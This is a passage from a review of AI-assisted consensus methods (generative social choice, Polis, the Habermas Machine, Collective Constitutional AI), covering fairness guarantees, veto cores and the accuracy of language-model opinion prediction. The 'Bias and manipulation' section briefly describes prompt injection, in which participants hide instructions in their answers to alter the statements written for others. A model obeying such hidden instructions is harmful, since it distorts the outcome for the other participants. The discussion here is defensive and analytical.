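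The public model's answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because the model declined to give opinions more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. They had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow individual principles.

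### One statement or several

| | Generative social choice | Polis | Habermas Machine | Collective Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the statements? | A language model | Participants | A language model | Participants, with editing by researchers |
| Who judges agreement? | A language model | Participants | A model for the 16 candidates, participants for the four finalists | Participants |
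| Output | A slate of several statements | Opinion groups and ranked statements | One statement | A list of principles and a model trained on them |
| Guarantee | BJR if the model answers perfectly, a weaker version if its errors are limited | No proportional representation | Properties of the Schulze rule, but no protection for minorities | At least 72.3% support in both groups for every selected statement |
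| Tested or deployed | Two pilots, each with 100 participants and 100 new raters | Used by local and national governments | Experiments with 5,734 UK participants | One experiment with 1,002 participants and two trained models |

A slate can contain one statement in favor of legal abortion and another in favor of a ban, as in the abortion pilot. Neither has to appeal to the other side, so both can be specific. But a slate doesn't produce an agreement, and someone still has to decide which statement to act on. A single statement could serve as a policy or the text of a contract, but it has to appeal to people who disagree, which can make it vague or let the majority dictate it.

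A minority can still influence a single statement. Tessler and colleagues estimated how much weight the Habermas Machine gave to minority opinions, using text embeddings to place each text between "agree" and "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the initial statements and 36% in the revised ones. The embeddings are a rough measure of opinion, since they explained 41% of the variation in participants' own ratings of their positions. The figures are also averages, so some minorities may have had much less influence.

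No study appears to have tested all four systems against each other. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, discusses generative social choice, Polis and the Habermas Machine together but compares only their designs. The closest to a direct test is a comparison with an earlier DeepMind consensus system, in which a language model did the scoring. The published results can't be used to rank the systems either, because the 84% from the abortion pilot measures how well people felt represented by one of five statements, while the Habermas Machine's 56% is a win rate against human writers.

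### A single statement that minorities can block

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) applies the query approach to single statements. Two of its five authors, Gölz and Procaccia, also worked on the original method. Chooi and colleagues argue that the Schulze rule is unsuited to finding common ground because it lets a slight majority override a minority. If 51% of a group prefer a statement to every alternative, it wins, even if the other 49% detest it.

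They propose choosing from the *proportional veto core* instead, an idea the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It is the set of statements that no group can block, and larger groups can block more easily. For example, 30% of participants can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. For 60% of participants, the threshold is only 40%. This protects groups that are too small for a place on a slate. Under BJR with five statements, 15% of participants are not guaranteed a statement, but here they can block one if they all prefer more than 85% of the alternatives to it.

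Chooi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that writes 100 statements, of which 99 are neutral and one insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult and everyone regards the neutral statements as interchangeable, the Schulze rule selects the insult. Under the veto core, two people out of 100 can block it, because a group of that size only has to prefer more than 98% of the statements to the insult, and these two prefer 99%.

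The number of possible texts may be infinite, so these percentages have to refer to a probability distribution, such as the output of a language model for a particular prompt. The choice of model and prompt affects who can block what. If the model wrote 99 insults and one neutral statement, the same two people could no longer block an insult. The researchers therefore say the distribution must be broadly acceptable to the voters. One option is to pick participants at random and have the model write a statement from each one's perspective.

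With infinitely many alternatives, it may be possible to block every statement, so the researchers allow some slack, ε, which raises the share of alternatives that a group must prefer to a statement in order to block it. At ε = 0.05, a group of 30% of people must prefer more than 75% of the alternatives. A statement's *critical ε* is the smallest slack at which no group can block it, so lower is better and zero is ideal.

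A generative query here samples a statement from the distribution, which is much easier than writing the best possible statement for a group. A discriminative query returns a participant's least favorite statement from a list, or their preference between two statements, instead of a rating. The procedure samples a large set of statements, then repeatedly picks a participant at random and removes that person's least favorite until one statement is left.

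Finding a suitable statement this way takes many queries. Generating one is quick, because for any ε, at least a share ε of the distribution is in the core. With ε = 0.1, 30 samples will include a suitable statement with at least 95% probability, and even 16, the number of candidates the Habermas Machine generates, would include one with at least 81% probability. Identifying it is harder. For the same ε and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires about 10,800 statements and almost as many removals. Nobody could pick a least favorite from thousands of texts, so in practice a model would have to predict the answers. The number of statements does not depend on population size, but it grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε², and the researchers prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

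Much smaller samples were enough in simulations. For each of six political topics, the researchers had gpt-5-mini play 100 people with invented biographies, writing a statement for each person and ranking all the statements on that person's behalf. Each voting rule had access to only 20 voters and 20 statements. A rule that selects from the veto core of this sample had an average critical ε of 0.0014 or less on every topic. The Schulze rule averaged 0.0108 on abortion and 0.004 or less on the other topics. That is several times worse, but 0.01 corresponds to one voter in 100. The Schulze rule therefore rarely did a minority much harm in these simulations, and the case against it rests mainly on the harm it could do in the worst case.

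The researchers also had a GPT model write its own common-ground statement, giving it different amounts of information. It did well with politically mixed voters. When all the voters were conservative, its statements on abortion were much worse, as these average critical ε values show:

| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Selection from the veto core of the sample | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
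| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |
| GPT, given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| GPT, given 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| GPT, given 20 statements and voters' rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| GPT, given descriptions of 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |

When the model knew only the topic, its statement was worse for conservative voters than a random choice from their own statements. The researchers had expected it to struggle with such voters because developers train these models to suit the general population. Giving the model descriptions of the voters helped most, but its statement was still far worse than one selected from the veto core. Results without any information about the conservative voters varied by topic. The model also did worse than a random statement on the environment, but it did better on healthcare, policing, the electoral college and trust in institutions.

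## Can one language model be trusted to write the statements and to judge agreement?

In the abortion pilot, GPT-4o wrote the candidate statements. It also predicted the ratings that determined which statements went on the slate and which participants each statement represented. Nobody consulted the participants again after they filled in the survey, whereas participants in Polis and the Habermas Machine have the final say.

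Choosing by predicted rating favours statements whose appeal the model overestimates. Suppose a group would rate each of three candidate statements at 4 out of 6, and the model predicts 3.5, 4 and 4.5. The process picks the third, whose predicted rating is half a point too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It also affects the choice of people, because the 20 with the highest predicted ratings will include many whose ratings the model overestimated.

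Errors in predicted ratings largely cancel out in a group's mean rating if they are independent from one person to the next. An average error of 0.93 points for individuals would shrink to about 0.2 points for the mean rating of a fixed group of 20. An error that shifts everyone's predicted rating of a statement by the same amount doesn't shrink. Boehmer and colleagues corrected PROSE for one such error, the high ratings that GPT-4o gave to short, generic statements. If GPT-4o also overrated a kind of wording that it often produces, that error would be harder to notice.

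### Predicting people's ratings

In the pilot, GPT-4o predicted a participant's rating from their survey answers, which included their ratings of the example statements and their reasons for each rating. Fish and colleagues averaged the seven rating levels, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, so a prediction could be a fraction such as 4.3.

The researchers tested GPT-4o's predictions by hiding one of each person's five example ratings at a time, which gave 500 predictions for 100 people. The average error was 0.93 on the seven-point scale. The process depends only on the order of the ratings, so they also compared pairs of predictions whose true ratings differed. GPT-4o put 86.7% of these pairs in the right order, while a constant guess would score 50%. Mistakes were rare when the true ratings were more than one level apart.

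When both ratings in a pair concerned the same statement, GPT-4o got 83.3% of the comparisons right. Comparisons of this kind determine who leaves the pool with a statement.

This test used real people's ratings, so it is good evidence that GPT-4o could predict opinions on abortion. But abortion may be an easy subject. Knowing whether a person is pro-choice or pro-life is enough to guess many of their ratings, and a rule based on this alone would have been a tougher benchmark than a constant guess. The test also doesn't measure the winner's curse, because the hidden statements, unlike those on the slate, weren't selected for their high predicted ratings. GPT-4o had written them before the survey to express five distinct positions.

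### Scoring the model's own writing

The generative query was harder to validate. No one can identify the best possible statement to use as a benchmark, and the 100 participants never saw the statements that GPT-4o wrote from their answers. Fish and colleagues instead drew 1,000 random groups of four participants and had GPT-4o write consensus statements for each group. They compared these with the four participants' own summaries of their positions, using GPT-4o's predicted ratings for every comparison.

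| Comparison | Expected by chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A participant prefers a generated statement to a random peer's | 50% | 74.5% |
| A participant's mean rating of three generated statements is higher than that of the three peers' statements | 50% | 87.2% |
| A generated statement beats all four participants' statements on the lowest rating in the group | 20% | 61.1% |
| The best of four generated statements beats all four participants' statements on the lowest rating | 50% | 79.0% |

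The results are well above chance, but the competition was fairly weak because the participants had been describing their own views without trying to write something that three strangers would accept.

Fish and colleagues compare the 87.2% with the 78% that Michiel Bakker and others reported in 2022 for DeepMind's earlier consensus system. They call their number favourable but warn that the comparison is not on equal terms. Bakker's participants rated the statements themselves, and human ratings may vary more than a model's predictions. His study also covered many policy questions and had less detail about each person's views. Other differences should have helped the DeepMind system. Each of its statements was the best of 16 according to a model of the participants' preferences, and the researchers discarded a third of the participants for rating inconsistently. The nine-point gap is no evidence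 that GPT-4o wrote better statements, because there were differences in both directions and people judged one system while a model judged the other.

Another experiment imitated the second round of the process. The researchers drew 50 random sets of 80 participants and, for each set, looked for a statement whose 20th-highest rating was as high as possible. A single attempt came close to the maximum for about half of the sets, but other attempts turned out badly. The best of four attempts came close almost every time.

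Much of this improvement is probably real, since a statement written for an unusual cluster may appeal to few people outside it. But the best of four would score higher than a single attempt even if all four were equally good, because the predictions contain errors. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because it used the same predictions to choose the winners and to score them.

### Why a low average error is not enough

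The fairness guarantee for imperfect answers requires a limit on the largest error, β, across all participants and all possible statements, which an average error doesn't provide. If 450 of the 500 test predictions had been off by half a point and the other 50 by 4.8 points, the average error would still have been 0.93.

The guarantee becomes worthless once the error β reaches 3, because it allows members of a coalition to fall short by at least 2β rating levels, and nobody can fall short by more than six on a scale from 0 to 6. The theorem shows how errors can add up in the worst case, but the pilot's accuracy figures can't be used with it to certify a particular slate.

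### Checks by people and by a second prompt

The high ratings of the final abortion slate came from 100 new participants, not from GPT-4o's predictions, so they should have been lower if the model had badly overrated its own statements. They provide less evidence about whether its predictions improved the choice of statements, because the rival slate, which involved no predicted ratings, scored nearly as well. They also don't show how the people who supplied the opinions would have rated the slate.

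PROSE has not had even this check. Boehmer and colleagues graded its slates with a separate GPT-4o prompt, because reusing the predictions PROSE had used to build them would have given it an unfair advantage. The grading prompt required GPT-4o to list what a statement omitted or contradicted before scoring it.

They tested both prompts on 51 Polis users from Bowling Green who had each upvoted at least five comments by other people and downvoted at least five. With either prompt, GPT-4o gave the upvoted comments a higher average score for 84% of the users. This is easier than rating a single statement, because it compares the average for five comments the user liked with the average for five they disliked.

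To check that the two prompts were independent, Boehmer and colleagues measured the gap between each user's upvoted and downvoted comments. The gaps from the two prompts had a correlation of only 0.13, which they take as evidence of relative independence. However, both prompts were right for 39 of the 51 users and exactly one was right for eight, so both were wrong for four. Two independent judges with the same error rates would both be wrong for about one. Four cases are too few to settle whether the prompts are independent, but errors that both prompts share are the ones that would inflate PROSE's scores.

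A low correlation is also only partly good news, because some of the disagreement between the prompts may be noise in one or both. Two accurate measurements of the same preferences should agree closely, unless the users hardly differ in how strongly they prefer the comments they upvoted.

For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues propose a confirming vote, which would let the participants check the slate themselves. If the vote revealed a violation of BJR, the organisers could run the process again or choose a slate that satisfies BJR with respect to the statements people had voted on. The result would then be no worse than that of a conventional process, even if the model's answers were arbitrarily bad.

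Neither pilot included such a vote, and it would take a lot of work. In a group of 100 with a slate of five, each person would judge up to 105 statements. A larger group would need a method that works when people vote on only some of the statements, the problem Wüthrich, Procaccia and others had studied in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*. The vote would also miss any compromise that no participant had written, although finding such compromises is one of the main reasons to use a language model.

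### Do models lack the ability to predict opinions?

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) argues that generative social choice assumes an ability that is weak in current models, especially on contested topics. His main evidence is 1,980 runs with groups of five AI agents, covering 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies and 11 model configurations. The agents deliberated in 1,320 of the runs. In the other 660, which served as a control, they answered the survey twice without discussion.

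He measured the results with the Deliberative Reason Index, which tests whether people who share reasons also share conclusions. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank a few policies. For each pair of participants, one correlation measures how similar their ratings are and another measures how similar their rankings are. The index is 1 minus twice the gap between the two correlations, averaged across pairs. If two people have a correlation of 0.6 on considerations and 0.5 on policies, the gap is 0.1 and their index is 0.8.

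Deliberation raised the index by about 0.099 in the human assemblies but by only 0.029 in the AI groups, even when the agents had detailed instructions on how to deliberate. Before deliberation, the agents' answers were also only about a third as varied as people's.

These runs don't test whether a model can predict a real person's views from information about that person, which generative social choice requires. The agents answered for themselves, with no information about any real person, so their similar answers are unsurprising. In the abortion pilot, by contrast, GPT-4o had a participant's own account of their views and several of their ratings. Flechtner also acknowledges that his framework belongs to the deliberative tradition and that theorists concerned with combining preferences might use other criteria. Generative social choice is mainly a method for combining preferences, and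 its participants do not deliberate.

A smaller experiment comes closer. Flechtner grouped real assembly members by their survey answers, turned each group's outlook into a written persona, and gave the personas to AI agents in 60 deliberations. The variety of the agents' answers rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, compared with an average of 18.8 in the human assemblies. Models can evidently give different answers when given different viewpoints, though they may exaggerate the differences. The experiment measured how the groups changed during deliberation, not whether an agent's answers matched those of the people behind its persona.

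Flechtner also cites a 2025 study in which Kreia Umbelino and Veri compared 54 models with 526 people across 24 cases. The models scored 0.18 on average and the people 0.34, but these models, too, had no information about individual participants. The study's more useful finding is that larger and newer models did not consistently do better, so GPT-4o's successors will not necessarily predict opinions better.

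His evidence may matter most when a statement raises a point that the participant never mentioned, because the model then has to infer an opinion from the person's other views. A model that connects reasons to policies differently from most people could get this wrong even when given a long survey response.

### A closer test of model judges

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked language models a question much closer to the discriminative query. They collected 3,000 opinions from US participants on ten topics and had five language models summarise them, using different numbers of opinions at a time. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated, among other things, how well a summary represented them. The researchers gave language models the same opinions and summaries and asked for the same ratings.

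The models' ratings correlated only weakly with people's, at around 0.30 to 0.35 for representativeness and no more than 0.4 on any measure. If ratings followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.35 would mean that the models put about 61% of pairs in the right order, compared with 86.7% in the abortion pilot.

Part of the difference probably comes from the task. These models were given one opinion from each person and no example ratings by that person. The summaries also covered many views, so people on opposite sides might rate one similarly, leaving less of a pattern to predict. The abortion statements each took a position, which makes reactions easier to predict. PROSE's statements take positions like the abortion statements, but it often has only a short review or comment from a person, so the pilot's accuracy figures shouldn't be assumed to apply to it.

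Zhu and colleagues then trained a small model on the human ratings to act as a judge. It reached a correlation of about 0.48 and took 0.03 seconds per summary, while most general models took more than eight. A judge like this could answer the discriminative queries in generative social choice, so the model that writes the statements would not also grade them. However, it would first have to be trained on human ratings, and a correlation of 0.48 is modest.

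Zhu and colleagues used the specialised judge to compare 18 language models as summarisers, and found that the models consistently under-represented minority views. This supports the decision to write statements for separate groups rather than summarise everyone in a single prompt. The same problem could still arise within a group of 20, although GPT-4o's prompt in the abortion pilot was to maximize the lowest level of agreement. The finding also rests on a model's judgment, and the judge's ranking of five summarisers matched people's less closely on representativeness (a correlation of 0.60) than on the other three measures.

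### Bias and manipulation

A biased model could distort a slate by writing poor statements for some groups or by misjudging what their members think. Both faults together are worse than either alone, because a model that writes weak statements for conservatives and overestimates conservatives' agreement with them will not look for better ones. In simulations by Chooi and colleagues, a GPT model's statements on abortion suited conservative voters badly, which suggests that poor statements for some groups are a realistic concern. Fish and colleagues summarised each participant's answers before writing statements, partly to reduce bias based on writing style, but they say that researchers must still study and counteract bias against groups and viewpoints.

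Participants could also try to manipulate the model by hiding instructions in their answers, an attack known as prompt injection. The generative query is more exposed than the discriminative query because it combines many people's views in one prompt, so one person's instruction might alter a statement meant for 20. A discriminative query contains only one participant's answers, so an instruction hidden there would directly affect only that person's predicted ratings. This offers some protection, since a manipulated statement would still need high predicted ratings from other people. Fish and colleagues say the process must be hardened against such attacks before anyone uses it for high-stakes decisions.

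### An objection that accuracy would not answer

In *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions, however well they predict. A journal version, *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, appeared in *Minds and Machines* in 2026.

They argue in part that people who disagree deeply need a reason to accept a result they dislike, and that a fair, transparent procedure can give them one. People who lose an ordinary vote can at least understand how the votes produced the outcome, but those left with a poor statement on a slate can't inspect why the model predicted that they would like it, even if they can follow the rule that selected it.

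They also object to using a model as a voter's proxy, even one that works well. They think parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves as well as for the decisions they produce, and that automating those parts loses something a correct prediction can't replace. They see better uses for language models in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, organise and hold leaders to account.

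How far this objection applies to generative social choice depends on how the slate is used. If it serves as a summary for officials or the public, it is closer to the informal uses that Lazar and Manuali support. Boehmer and colleagues say their own work should at most inform decisions. The objection is stronger against the original paper's broader ambition to design voting rules with AI components. In that case, the proposed confirming vote would help with the complaint about transparency, since participants could compare the slate with their own statements and reject it. The vote would help less with the complaint about proxies, because the model would still have stood in for participants while the slate was being written.
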